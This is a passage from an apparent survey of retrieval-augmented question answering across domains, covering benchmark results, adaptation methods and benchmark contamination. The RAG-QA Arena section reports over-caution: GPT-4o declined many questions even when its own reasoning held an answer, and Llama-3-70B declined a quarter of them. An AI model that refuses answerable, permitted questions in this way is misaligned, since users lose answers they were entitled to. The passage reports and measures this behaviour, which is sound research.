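| Course syllabi | 0.40 | 0.26 | -0.14 | -0.07 |
| IBM support notes | 0.49 | 0.59 | +0.10 | +0.02 |

Retrieval helped Llama-3-8B on ten of the twelve datasets. The gain on science is probably overstated, because the model's closed-book score of 0.33 is oddly low compared with the much smaller model's 0.49. Both models did worse with retrieval on finance and course syllabi, apparently for different reasons.

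The finance drop may not be real. Another table in the same paper gives Llama-3-8B a score of 0.545, apparently with the same retriever, reranker and answers. The gap between the two published scores is almost as large as the supposed drop. When a different judge graded four models' answers, retrieval changed each model's finance score by less than 0.02, raising three and lowering one. So retrieval seems to have made little difference on finance, perhaps because a model already knows the usual advice and the reference answer is one forum user's particular version of it.

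On the syllabi, the retriever was the main problem. Llama-3-8B scored 0.29 with SPLADE-v3 and the reranker, 0.56 with BM25 alone, and 0.61 with BM25 and the reranker. The other two generators also improved with BM25. A typical question begins with a course code such as "UMASS-Math3312023". BM25 can match this rare string to the title at the start of each passage, while a learned retriever can easily return another course's grading rules. On Natural Questions, though, BM25 was the worst of the retrievers tested. If a benchmark uses one retriever for every domain, readers can therefore attribute low scores to the domain when a different retriever would raise them.

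Irrelevant passages don't always reduce accuracy this much. When Misrahi and colleagues replaced four of the five passages with random ones, Llama-3-8B kept about 93% of its score on biomedicine, IBM notes and finance. A random passage is presumably easier to ignore than the grading rules of the wrong course, which look like an answer.

Retrieval also lowered the average score in *TEMPO* (2026), a benchmark of questions from 13 Stack Exchange sites. The questions often require evidence from more than one time period. Llama-3-70B generated the answers, and GPT-4o graded them from 0 to 100.

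| Documents given to the generator | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 77.3 |
| From BM25 | 73.8 |
| From BGE, a dense retriever | 74.8 |
| From DiVeR, the best retriever tested | 75.6 |
| Oracle documents | 80.5 |

*TEMPO* suggests that documents about the wrong period misled the generator. That would fit the syllabus result, since such documents also look relevant. But even perfect documents raised the model's score by only 3.2 points over answering from memory, so retrieval can't help much on this test.

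### Win rates in RAG-QA Arena

*RAG-QA Arena* replaced short references with full written answers, which should remove most of the length problem in *RobustQA*. The table shows how often three of the 2024 models beat the human-written answer when Han and colleagues gave them five passages per question. The domains are in order of reference length.

| Domain | Words in reference | GPT-4o wins (%) | GPT-4 Turbo wins (%) | Mixtral-8x22B wins (%) | GPT-4o declines (%) |
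|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | 30 | 52.9 | 36.0 | 37.0 | 10.4 |
| Recreation | 60 | 40.4 | 36.7 | 34.4 | 19.8 |
| Finance | 69 | 38.4 | 40.6 | 44.1 | 26.8 |
| Writing | 88 | 28.4 | 26.2 | 25.9 | 13.9 |
| Science | 92 | 42.8 | 42.6 | 45.0 | 14.7 |
| Lifestyle | 100 | 25.1 | 23.2 | 21.3 | 13.9 |
| Technology | 100 | 35.6 | 36.6 | 33.9 | 11.2 |

Reference length may affect win rates, but it doesn't explain why lifestyle and writing questions are so hard for all three models. GPT-4o did best on biomedical questions, which have the shortest references, and worst on lifestyle questions, which have some of the longest. The correlation between its win rate and reference length is -0.79, but this weakens to -0.5 without the biomedical domain. For GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral, the correlation is only about -0.3. Lifestyle and technology references are equally long, yet GPT-4o's win rates in those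 two domains are about 10 points apart.

Finance is the worst domain for every system in *RobustQA* but Mixtral's second-best in the Arena. The two benchmarks use largely the same questions and posts, so the low finance scores in *RobustQA* reflect the token F1 metric at least as much as the difficulty of finance.

GPT-4o's finance result also depends on how often it declined to answer. Assuming every declined question was counted as a loss, it won about 52% of the finance questions it tried to answer, but only 29% of the lifestyle questions it tried. Declining therefore lowered its finance result a lot, while its lifestyle answers were worse than the human ones. Some of the finance refusals were surely justified, because ColBERTv2's top five passages contained a marked answer for only about half of the finance questions.

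One instruction in the prompt had a much larger effect. Han and colleagues first asked every model to think step by step in fewer than 50 words and then answer. With this prompt, GPT-4o replied that it couldn't find an answer to 48.3% of the questions. In 16 of the 20 such cases they examined, it had included an answer in its reasoning but then declined to give it. Removing the instruction lowered the rate to 16.9%. Without this check, the higher rate could have been mistaken for poor performance in unfamiliar domains. They removed the instruction only for GPT-4o because the other models didn't have this problem, so the published comparison uses a slightly different prompt for GPT-4o.

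Being larger didn't prevent over-caution either. Llama-3-70B declined 25.7% of the questions, compared with 12.6% for Llama-3-8B. Their win rates were almost the same, at 21.7% and 20.4%.

Giving the models ten passages instead of five raised GPT-4o's overall win rate from 36.9% to 41.3%, the best result in the study. GPT-4 Turbo gained 6.2 points and Mixtral 3.6. Incomplete retrieval was therefore part of the problem. The human writers had an advantage because they saw all the documents labelled as relevant.

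### Whether a good score at home predicts a good score elsewhere

*BEIR* found that a retriever's score on its source domain poorly predicts its score on other collections. Question-answering models seem to behave differently. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) evaluated more than 350 models on 16 datasets and found that, in many cases, a model's in-distribution score alone determined its score on different data.

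In *RobustQA*, the ranking on Natural Questions mostly holds in other domains for answering systems but not for retrievers. For the five answering systems, the rank correlation between Natural Questions and the eight-domain average is 0.9. Only two extractive readers swap places, and they were 0.06 points apart on Natural Questions. For the seven retrievers, the correlation is -0.2, mainly because DPR comes first on Natural Questions and last elsewhere.

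The training data probably explains much of this. All five answering systems finished their training on Natural Questions, so a higher score there mostly reflects a more capable model. The retrievers were trained on Natural Questions or MS MARCO, or not trained at all, so a high score on Natural Questions could mean that a retriever had specialised in it. If so, Natural Questions scores are most useful for comparing retrievers or answering systems with similar training.

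In-domain accuracy predicts how systems rank in a new domain better than it predicts how much accuracy they lose. Atlas-base and the extractive reader had similar scores on Natural Questions but lost 24 and 31 points, respectively, out of domain. Awadalla and colleagues also found exceptions among models that answered without task-specific training or from a few examples in the prompt, which were more robust than fully fine-tuned models. Most current systems use language models in this way, so the losses measured in older systems are a poor guide to how current ones will perform.

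### Results with 2026 models

Current language models train on such varied text that they have no obvious source domain. Newer benchmarks therefore mostly compare scores across domains, without an in-domain baseline like the score on Natural Questions. They also include harder tasks, such as long conversations and searches through thousands of files.

In *MTRAG* (2025), a benchmark of conversations, models did about equally well in all domains except finance, where they tended to do worse. The finance documents are again from FiQA, so this isn't independent evidence that finance is difficult. Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026) added web pages from banks and telecom companies in *MTRAG-UN*. On average, the best retriever's top five results contained 32% of the relevant passages for banking and 39% for telecoms, compared with 52% for the older domains. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest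 that retrieval is harder in the new domains because different companies' pages on a topic such as checking accounts are too alike, and because the documents are longer and refer to one another more.

When the generators received the right passages, however, banking and telecoms were no harder than the other domains. The older domains tended to score lower because of FiQA. The two new domains are therefore hard to search but not especially hard to answer questions from, and an end-to-end score alone would not have shown this.

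Across the whole benchmark, replacing retrieved passages with reference passages raised the 13 open-weight models' average score only from 0.57 to 0.62, as graded by a language model against reference answers. The reference answers scored 0.92 with retrieved passages and 0.96 with reference passages. Much of the remaining gap comes from questions that the documents don't answer or that are too vague to answer without asking the user for details. Given a vague question, models usually picked one interpretation and answered that. But they have improved at admitting that the documents contain no answer. Rosenthal and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-OSS models often did so, while no model in the earlier benchmark handled such questions well.

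The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, also graded the answers. It led the next model by 0.76 to 0.68 on its own grades with reference passages, but only by 0.46 to 0.45 on a measure calculated by formula. Its lead may therefore come partly from favoring its own answers.

In conversations, retrieval can also fail because a question makes no sense without the earlier turns, which is true of almost half of the answerable questions. For these, the best retriever found 39% of the relevant passages when it searched with the last message alone and 52% when a language model first rewrote that message as a complete question.

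Combining models can reduce answering errors. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes the system that placed first of 26 teams in a competition on such conversations, in which systems received the reference passages. Seven language models each answered with two prompts, and an eighth model chose the best answer. The system scored 0.783, compared with 0.639 for the best baseline. This gain involved no change in retrieval, but the system had to generate up to 14 draft answers per question.

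For questions with short, definite answers, the strongest models make few mistakes once they have the right documents. *CORTEX* (2026) tested eight models on questions that each need two documents. On the questions that link one document to another, GPT-5.4 answered 47.2% correctly from memory and 96.1% with both documents. Most of the eight models scored above 80% with the documents. The small Llama and Mistral models scored well below that with oracle passages, although the questions and scoring differ.

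Finding the documents was much harder, even among only 6,000 candidates. Searching repeatedly didn't always help: it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 24.9 points, but only to 63.0%, and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 13.2 points.

*AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest differences between domains, on a benchmark of workplace documents. The benchmark has 362 questions on eight collections, which together hold 9,664 reports, yearbooks and tables. An agent searches these documents with command-line tools, combines figures from several files and submits one number. Checking that number exactly avoids the problems of both token F1 and LLM judges. The table shows accuracy for the best three of eight models.

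| Domain | Questions | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) | GLM-5.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture and energy | 71 | 66.2 | 60.6 | 59.2 |
| Construction and property | 29 | 69.0 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| Business | 50 | 72.0 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| Education and science | 49 | 59.2 | 49.0 | 34.7 |
| Finance | 39 | 41.0 | 53.9 | 56.4 |
| Healthcare | 34 | 64.7 | 52.9 | 50.0 |
| Law | 35 | 51.4 | 62.9 | 51.4 |
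| Technology | 55 | 49.1 | 61.8 | 52.7 |
| All | 362 | 59.4 | 54.7 | 50.0 |

Business is Gemini's best domain and GPT-5.5's worst, so business documents shouldn't be called easy or hard in general. The gap there is 17 questions out of 50, which is unlikely to be chance. On finance, the three models are within six questions of each other, and another set of 39 questions could easily change their order.

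The selection of questions may also have favoured Gemini. The researchers discarded every question that GPT-5.5 and two DeepSeek models all answered correctly. GPT-5.5 therefore lost a correct answer with each discarded question, while Gemini lost one only if it had also answered correctly. Gemini's overall lead of 4.7 points could partly reflect this rule. The large gap on business is harder to explain this way, because GPT-5.5 did better than Gemini on finance, law and technology under the same rule.

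## Whether training and adaptation close the gap

Further training can recover some of the accuracy that a system loses in a new domain, and the kind of training that works suggests what the system lacked. If unlabelled documents from the domain help, unfamiliar vocabulary was probably part of the problem. If the system needs questions and answers as well, it also had to learn what people in that domain ask or what kind of answer they expect. Most methods change several things at once, however, so it is rarely clear which change helped.

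### Training on the target documents

A developer always has the documents, so the easiest method is to train on their raw text. Han and colleagues did this with BERT, the language model underlying their extractive reader, using at most 20 million words, or about 200,000 passages. They left out the passages that answer test questions. They then trained the reader on Natural Questions as before and gave it passages from the same retriever, so any change in the results came from the reader.

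The extra text raised the average F1 over the eight *RobustQA* domains from 18.81 to 21.04, which closed only about 7% of the gap to the reader's score of 49.4 on Natural Questions. Writing gained the most (3.8 points) and SearchQA the least (0.2). Finance gained 1.3. If the limit of 200,000 passages applied to each domain separately, the sample could have included nearly the whole finance collection, and more text of this kind wouldn't have helped much.

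Vocabulary seems to be a small part of the problem. The reader learned from Natural Questions to give short answers, and training on raw text can't correct that. One finance question is about how to calculate the rent a business should pay for space in its owner's house. Even after the extra training, the reader answered "100%", although the retrieved post's advice was to check local prices for similar offices and charge for the share of time the space is in use.

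Han and colleagues also tried to make the reader's internal representation of text less dependent on the domain. They trained a classifier to tell source text from target text, found a small change to each passage's vector that worsened the classifier's prediction, and trained the model to treat the original and altered vectors alike. F1 rose by 1.2 points on BioASQ and 1.6 on SearchQA, but the method didn't work well in the other domains. BioASQ and SearchQA have short answers like those in Natural Questions, so perhaps the method helps only when the target domain's answers resemble those in the source domain.

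### Synthetic questions for training

Dua and colleagues made training questions from the target documents in three ways:

- **Question generation:** a model trained on general questions receives a target passage and a possible answer from it, and writes a question.
- **Cloze questions:** a program takes a sentence from the target documents and replaces a name or phrase with a gap. This needs no question-writing model.
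- **Eight-example prompting:** PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, sees eight examples from the target dataset. It then receives a new passage followed by "the doctor said" for medical abstracts, or "the engineer said" for software posts, and completes the sentence.

For the prompting method, Dua and colleagues discarded any sentence that contained a number, copied nothing from the passage, or shared less than 75% of its words with the passage. They checked 20 of the remaining sentences per dataset and found more than 70% correct. They trained the retriever on about 8,000 sentences per dataset, each paired with its passage.

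In all three cases, they added the new material to the general training data and trained a new DPR retriever and a new reader. The table shows the reader's token F1 when BM25 retrieves the passages. The last column gives the F1 of a reader trained on the target dataset's real questions.

| Dataset | Shift | Before | Cloze | Generated questions | Eight examples | Real questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
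| SearchQA | None | 34.6 | 38.8 | 37.2 | 37.6 | 60.3 |
| BioASQ | Concept | 45.3 | 49.4 | 46.4 | 50.6 | 55.9 |
| Quasar-T | Concept | 34.9 | 41.9 | 44.7 | 45.8 | 54.5 |
| Quasar-S | Covariate | 10.2 | 21.7 | 17.4 | 34.2 | 61.8 |
| NewsQA | Full | 18.5 | 21.2 | 12.7 | 23.3 | 30.6 |
| CliCR | Full | 6.1 | 7.3 | 10.5 | 19.4 | 34.5 |

(The paper gives two different scores for the unadapted reader on some datasets, such as 6.4 and 18.5 on NewsQA. The "before" column has the ones from the adaptation experiments.)

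On five of the six datasets, prompting with only eight labelled examples closed between 40% and 56% of the gap to a reader trained on real questions. The largest gain was on Quasar-S's software questions, where F1 rose from 10.2 to 34.2.

On SearchQA, no method closed more than about a sixth of the gap. PaLM scored 61.5 there without any passages, so the small reader may mainly have lacked trivia knowledge, which training on real quiz questions can supply. On Quasar-S, CliCR, NewsQA and BioASQ, PaLM without passages scored 9 to 19 points lower than the small adapted reader.

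### Which kind of shift responds

Dua and colleagues expected the methods that need no target examples to work under concept or covariate shift, where either the input or the expected answers still match the source domain, and to do little under full shift. They report average gains of about 8.5 points under concept or covariate shift and 3.5 under full shift. Those averages use the better of the two methods for each dataset, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. With cloze questions alone, the gains were 7.5 and 2.0 points. With generated questions alone, scores rose 6.0 points under concept or covariate shift and fell 0.7 under full shift.

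They report that eight-example prompting gained an average of 12.1 points under full shift, and they conclude that datasets with this shift need target examples. But the published scores for CliCR and NewsQA imply gains of 13.3 and 4.8 points, an average of 9.0. On the three datasets with a concept or covariate shift, the same method gained an average of 13.4 points. It beat the better of the other two methods by about five points in both groups, so the scores don't support a special need for examples under full shift.

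It also isn't clear whether the advantage comes from the eight examples or from the model, because eight-example prompting used a far larger model to write the training material.

The retriever results fit the shift labels much better. Prompting raised the share of questions with an answer-containing passage in DPR's top 100 by 22 points on Quasar-S, 10 on NewsQA and 5 on CliCR. The generalizability test had counted the input of these three datasets as unfamiliar. On the three datasets whose input it had counted as matching, the gain was less than one point. With six datasets, a split this clean would occur by chance only one time in 20, so the retriever half of the test seems to predict where retraining the retriever is worth the effort.

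The reader half did less well. It counted the answers in Quasar-S as matching, yet retraining the reader helped most on exactly that dataset.

A separate experiment on BioASQ suggests that the mix of answer types in the training data matters. Dua and colleagues picked 50,000 names and terms as answers and wrote questions for them, varying only how they picked the answers. The reader scored 33.5 with random selection, 39.1 when every answer type was equally common and 41.3 when the mix of types matched BioASQ's own training answers. A developer who knows roughly what kinds of answers users want can therefore choose training answers to match, without labelling any questions.

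### When synthetic questions make retrieval worse

Thakur and colleagues tested a similar method, GenQ, in *BEIR*. They trained T5, a text-generating model, to write queries like those in MS MARCO. T5 then wrote five queries per document for up to 100,000 documents in each target dataset. Finally, they continued training a separate copy of the dense retriever TAS-B on each dataset's query-document pairs.

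GenQ beat TAS-B on eight of the 18 unfamiliar datasets, tied on one and lost on nine. The table shows nDCG@10 for some of them.

| Dataset | Documents | TAS-B | GenQ | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | Covid-19 research | 0.481 | 0.619 | 0.656 |
| BioASQ | Medical abstracts | 0.383 | 0.398 | 0.465 |
| FiQA | Finance posts | 0.300 | 0.308 | 0.236 |
| CQADupStack | StackExchange posts | 0.314 | 0.347 | 0.299 |
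| SCIDOCS | Scientific papers | 0.149 | 0.143 | 0.158 |
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 0.463 | 0.358 | 0.329 |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia | 0.584 | 0.534 | 0.603 |
| FEVER | Wikipedia | 0.700 | 0.669 | 0.753 |

Thakur and colleagues conclude that GenQ helps in specialised domains and hurts in general ones. The harm in general domains is well supported, since GenQ lost on all five Wikipedia datasets, by 0.059 on average. The evidence that it helps in specialised domains is weaker, because the finance gain is tiny, the SCIDOCS score fell slightly, and GenQ still trails BM25 on both biomedical datasets in the table.

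The one large gain, on TREC-COVID, may have come mainly from weakening TAS-B's preference for very short documents rather than from adapting it to medicine. GenQ's extra training may have had this effect because it kept only one of the two loss functions from TAS-B's training.

The losses on Wikipedia may have occurred because TAS-B had already learned from real search queries on general subjects, and T5's imitations were worse training data. The limit of 100,000 documents, less than 4% of the Natural Questions collection, is a less likely cause, since the BioASQ sample was under 1% of its collection and the score there rose. Dua and colleagues saw something similar on SearchQA, the dataset closest to their source domain, where training on cloze and generated questions lowered DPR's retrieval score from 63.0 to 52.9 and 54.7, respectively. Synthetic questions apparently help a retriever when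 its existing training is a poor match for the collection, but can lower its scores when the match is already good.

### Fine-tuning the generator on general questions

A developer might instead train the generator once, on many general questions with retrieved passages, and hope that it learns to use any kind of document. Misrahi and colleagues tested this with about 450,000 questions from ten datasets, including Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. Each training example had a question, five retrieved documents from Wikipedia or MS MARCO, and the dataset's own answer, usually a few words. They used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and keeps the model's original weights fixed.

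The table shows the scores, from 0 to 1, that a language model gave Llama-3-8B's answers before and after training. Llama-3-8B answers with retrieved documents in every column.

| Test sets | Untuned | Short answers | Short answers, attention only | Teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Biomedical | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| SearchQA | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
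| Films, syllabi, IBM notes | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Finance and forums (long answers) | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| All datasets | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on short answers raised the score on SearchQA from 0.75 to 0.82 but lowered it on the long-answer sets from 0.61 to 0.49. With the same fine-tuning, Mistral-7B's score rose from 0.72 to 0.85 on SearchQA and fell from 0.65 to 0.53 on the long-answer sets.

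The length of the expected answer predicts these changes better than the subject does. In the group of films, syllabi and IBM notes, the average stayed at 0.49 because gains on the first two offset a loss on the third. Scores rose from 0.63 to 0.66 on film questions, which have short answers, and from 0.26 to 0.35 on syllabus questions. They fell from 0.59 to 0.46 on the IBM notes, which need longer answers. On the finance and forum sets, the tuned model's answers contained only 7% of the words in the reference answers, compared with at least 34% before training. The model had evidently learned to answer in a few words and kept doing so on questions that needed longer answers.

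Misrahi and colleagues also considered whether the model needed to get better at finding the relevant passage, so they trained only the parts of the attention mechanism that determine which words the model draws on. This did much less damage to long answers and raised the syllabus score from 0.26 to 0.38. But it's hard to tell whether the model got better at finding evidence or whether the more limited training just changed its writing less.

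Adding random irrelevant documents during training lowered Llama-3.2-1B's score in all five groups by 0.01 to 0.04, although this method is meant to teach a model to ignore bad passages. The score fell whether the training answers were short or came from a teacher model.

### Training on a teacher's answers

The last column of the table comes from sequence-level distillation. A teacher model, here Mistral-7B, receives each training question with its five retrieved documents and writes an answer. The student then trains on that answer in place of the dataset's short one. The student minimises the same quantity as before,

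−sum over t of log p(y_t | earlier words of the answer, question, documents)

where y_t is the t-th token of the training answer. Only y changes. If the question is which topoisomerase is essential in yeast, y might go from "topoisomerase II" to a sentence or two explaining what the documents report about the enzyme.

Training on the teacher's answers raised Llama-3-8B's average to 0.66, compared with 0.61 untuned and 0.58 after training on short answers. Llama-3.2-1B gained more, from 0.51 to 0.60. With the teacher's answers, Misrahi and colleagues got similar results whichever parts of the model they trained, so the answers mattered more than the choice of weights.

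Several things could explain why distillation transfers better. Llama already writes much like the teacher, so training doesn't have to push it towards an unnatural format. The teacher also uses the documents to explain its answers, which gives the student practice in using documents. Finally, the teacher wrote each answer from the same five documents that the student sees, whereas a dataset's own answer may not appear in them. Training on such an answer teaches a model to produce answers that its evidence doesn't support.

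Some of the gain may still be stylistic. On the long-answer sets, the judge's score for Llama-3-8B rose from 0.61 to 0.67, but the share of reference words in its answers was 34%, no higher than before training (one table in the paper puts the earlier figure at 42%). The claim-by-claim checker also scores the distilled model higher for restating the question less often. The judge's scores all come from one model, SOLAR, and a second judge sometimes disagreed with it.

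Tests with oracle passages are better evidence that the students learned to use documents. After distillation, Llama-3.2-1B's score on BioASQ rose from 0.69 to 0.77, and the share of reference words that appeared in its answers rose from 52% to 67%. BioASQ's reference answers are short, so elaborate explanations shouldn't help much, although a longer answer has more chances to include the right words. Llama-3-8B's score rose only from 0.78 to 0.81. The smaller model probably learned something about reading evidence, but it's hard to tell whether the larger one improved modestly or just changed its style of answering.

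Training the generator does not make up for retrieving the wrong documents. Distillation raised Llama-3-8B's syllabus score from 0.26 to 0.37, but the untuned model scored 0.56 when the retriever was switched to BM25.

### Systems trained to search or filter

Newer systems also learn the steps between the question and the answer, such as deciding what to search for or which words of a passage to use. Developers usually train these systems on Wikipedia questions and report how well they transfer to other questions, but only some of the tests also change the documents.

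The *ReFilter* system of Chen and colleagues feeds retrieved passages into the language model's internal state instead of its prompt. A separate encoder turns each token of the passages into a vector, and a small trained gate compares that vector with the internal state and gives it a weight between 0 and 1. The system multiplies this weight by a second one that depends only on the token's position, then adds the weighted sum of the vectors to the internal state. The language model stays unchanged.

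On the medical questions, ReFilter had the best average with each of four language models, but it led the next-best method by at most 1.78 points. Only the questions were new, since ReFilter still searched Wikipedia. Its position weights in particular may work less well with new documents. Chen and colleagues suggest that these weights capture regularities such as higher-ranked passages or titles being more useful. Those regularities might not hold in a collection with a different layout, or with a worse retriever.

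Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *TRIO*, changed the documents as well. TRIO consists of three separately trained models, all of which learned from 8,148 questions about Wikipedia:

1. The answering model learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward for matching the reference answer and a penalty for writing too much.
2. The query model proposes further searches. Its reward is the answer's F1 after the new search minus the F1 before it, so it earns nothing for a search that doesn't improve the answer.
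3. The judge model decides when to stop searching. To label its training examples, the answering model tries each question 16 times with the passages found so far. If all 16 answers are right, the label is "sufficient", and if all are wrong, "insufficient". Ren and colleagues discarded the mixed cases.

For the transfer test, the systems answered biomedical research questions from PubMedQA using a corpus of 270,000 biomedical texts. The Wikipedia column shows the average share of exact matches on five other question sets.

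| System | Trained to search or answer | Wikipedia | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuRe | No | 0.176 | 0.256 |
| IRCoT | No | 0.151 | 0.458 |
| Search-R1 | Yes | 0.403 | 0.568 |
| Self-RAG | Yes | 0.153 | 0.628 |
| DRAG | No | 0.249 | 0.644 |
| TRIO-4B | Yes | 0.399 | 0.666 |
| Iter-RetGen | No | 0.228 | 0.716 |
| TRIO-8B | Yes | 0.429 | 0.766 |

Search-R1 trains a single model to reason and search, while Iter-RetGen alternates between searching and drafting an answer with an untrained model. Search-R1 did far better than Iter-RetGen on Wikipedia but much worse on PubMedQA. Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that untrained models transfer better. That can't be a general rule, because IRCoT and SuRe also need no such training and came last, while TRIO-8B came first.

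The required answer format may explain part of the ranking. PubMedQA's answers are "yes", "no" or "maybe", so random guessing would score about a third. SuRe scored less than that, probably because it gave answers in the wrong format, since ignorance of medicine alone would hardly make a system do worse than guessing. Search-R1 may have had a milder version of this problem, whereas TRIO's training explicitly discourages explanations. TRIO-8B's lead over Iter-RetGen is also less secure than it looks. All the scores are multiples of 0.002, which suggests a test of 500 questions and a lead of 25 questions. The comparison doesn't include TRIO's base model without the training, so it can't show how much the training contributed in the new domain.

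Ren and colleagues did measure that contribution on Wikipedia, where only the questions were unfamiliar. Replacing the trained judge with an untrained one changed exact matches by less than 2% on the two question sets that supplied training data, but lowered them by 14% on MuSiQue, which supplied none. They suspect the judge of overfitting, but its training helped more on unfamiliar questions, which suggests the opposite. The reward's design also mattered. TRIO's answering model is trained in two stages, with different rewards and amounts of text. With only the second stage's reward, scores fell by about 6% on the familiar question sets and 17% on two unfamiliar ones.

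Poorer search results could also explain Search-R1's weak performance on PubMedQA. When Ren and colleagues replaced three of the top five passages with irrelevant ones, Search-R1's exact-match score on MuSiQue fell from 0.184 to 0.014, while TRIO-8B's fell from 0.186 to 0.135. Retrievers often do worse on unfamiliar collections, so a system that has learned to rely on good Wikipedia results could lose accuracy on them even if it interprets the questions correctly.

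## Whether a public benchmark is still out-of-domain

The comparisons so far mostly treat a target dataset as unfamiliar if the developers didn't deliberately train on it. That was reasonable for *BEIR* in 2021, when most of the systems compared were trained only on MS MARCO. Roig (2025) writes in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* that *BEIR* is no longer a true zero-shot benchmark because researchers now routinely train on its datasets.

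### How a test becomes familiar

A developer can legitimately train on the training questions of FiQA, the finance dataset, and report a score on its test questions, but the test is then no longer out-of-domain. The retriever's score rises because it has learned how these users phrase their questions and what kind of post counts as relevant. Tateno gives the example of Multilingual E5 and BGE-M3, two embedding models whose training data includes MS MARCO and MIRACL, a search benchmark in 18 languages.

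Answer scores can rise even more, because the generator also learns the style of the benchmark's answers. The reader that Dua and colleagues tested on Quasar-S, a dataset of software questions, gained about 50 points of token F1 from training on questions from that dataset. The reader was small by current standards, and a modern generator would probably gain less.

A model can also train on data that only resembles the benchmark, such as other threads from the same forum or synthetic questions in the same style. This should raise both scores for the same reasons, though probably by less. It is harder to trace, since a list of the training datasets wouldn't include the benchmark. Training on similar data isn't necessarily a fault, since a company that wants to search finance posts is well served by a retriever trained on them. But that retriever's FiQA score is weak evidence of how it would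 handle clinical notes.

Overlap with pretraining data is the hardest kind to rule out. A generator trained on much of the web may have learned the contents of the documents, or even the test questions and their answers. It can then answer correctly when the retriever has found nothing useful, which raises the answer score and hides the retrieval failure. Retrieval scores are less affected, because training on a post doesn't teach a model which question the post should match. Forums may be an exception, because a question and its replies usually appear on the same web page. A retriever based on a language model trained on that page may already have learned the pairing that the benchmark tests. Tateno argues that nobody can exclude such overlap, even if developers disclose their training data.

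### MTEB's zero-shot score

The maintainers of MTEB, the benchmark for embedding models, ask developers which datasets they trained on. Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, use the answers to compute a zero-shot score:

z = 1 − n_train / n_total

Here n_total is the number of datasets in the benchmark, and n_train is the number the model trained on. The embedding model e5-mistral-7b-instruct has a score of 95% on the second English version of MTEB, so it trained on about 5% of the datasets. Chung and colleagues take its strong results across the benchmark as a sign that it generalises well. On the older English version, they found that the top models ranked highest because they had trained on benchmark tasks.

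They call z a coarse estimate. It counts a dataset the same way whether the model trained on a hundred of its questions or all of them, and it doesn't account for pretraining or for training on similar data. It also covers all of MTEB's task types, including classification and clustering. Suppose a benchmark has 40 datasets, ten of which test retrieval, and a model has trained on four of those ten and none of the other 30. Its z is 90%, but only 60% of the retrieval datasets are new to it.

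The score can even rise without any change to the model. According to *Granite Embedding R2 Models* (2025), the second version of MTEB left out MS MARCO and Natural Questions because developers often train on them. A model trained on both is therefore no longer penalized for it. The removal makes the test fairer, but a high z on the new version doesn't mean that the model was never trained on a standard retrieval dataset.

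At first, the maintainers used z to filter the leaderboard, showing only models with a score of 100% and models whose training data was unknown. This removed any model whose developer admitted to training it on even one benchmark dataset, but kept a model trained on ten if its developer disclosed nothing. After users objected that this penalised honesty, the maintainers switched to a more detailed display. Futurum Group's *Does the New MTEB Leaderboard Set a New Standard* reports that users of the rebuilt leaderboard can check whether a model was trained on the benchmark's data.

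Contributors had debated what to do about models with undisclosed training data in the January 2025 discussion of x-tabdeveloping's *Zero shot* (2025), the code change that added the filter. One wanted to remove all of these models, arguing that listing them rewards secrecy. Kenneth Enevoldsen, a maintainer, feared that people who couldn't find the well-known commercial models would use another leaderboard. Another suggestion was to let companies certify that they hadn't trained on the benchmark, without revealing what they had trained on.

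Luke Merrick, a developer of the Arctic Embed models, offered some evidence of overfitting in the same discussion. He reported that rival models were competitive on MIRACL but much less so on CLEF, a little-known benchmark they hadn't trained on. Merrick was judging his own competitors, but this kind of comparison is more informative than z because it measures whether a model's standing holds up on an obscure test. He advised keeping the test data secret.

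### RTEB's private datasets

RTEB, which the MTEB maintainers launched in October 2025, keeps part of its data secret. Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025) lists 20 open datasets and 13 private ones. Anyone can download the open datasets and reproduce a score. For the private ones, the maintainers publish a description, statistics and a few examples, and they run the models themselves. They have also promised not to publish models trained on the private data. According to the launch post, a large drop in a model's score from the open to the private datasets is a sign of overfitting, and some models already show one.

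A drop alone is weak evidence, because the two parts contain different datasets and one may be harder. In *Evaluating static models on RTEB*, stephantul reports results for four static models, which are very simple embedding models that give each word or piece of a word one fixed vector, whatever the surrounding text. All four scored much higher on the private part.

| Model | How it learned | MTEB | RTEB, open | RTEB, private | Difference |
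|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| potion-multilingual-128m | Imitating a larger model | 47.23 | 23.23 | 36.63 | +13.40 |
| static-similarity-mrl-multilingual-v1 | Sentence datasets | 47.24 | 24.54 | 43.73 | +19.19 |
| potion-base-8m | Imitating a larger model | 53.30 | 24.11 | 37.45 | +13.34 |
| static-retrieval-mrl-en-v1 | Sentence datasets | 51.25 | 29.09 | 44.48 | +15.39 |

(The first two models took the multilingual versions of both benchmarks, and the other two took the English versions.)

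The private part is evidently easier for these models. If it is also easier for larger ones, a model with equal scores on both parts might have overfitted to the open part, although it shows no drop at all. A fairer measure subtracts the difference for a baseline model B:

relative gap(R) = [private(R) − open(R)] − [private(B) − open(B)]

The first model in the table has a relative gap of −5.8 points when the second is the baseline. The two scored almost the same on MTEB and were only 1.3 points apart on the open datasets, but they were 7.1 points apart on the private ones, so most of the difference was visible only on private data. Stephantul had expected the opposite, because imitating a larger model seemed likely to generalise better than training for a particular task.

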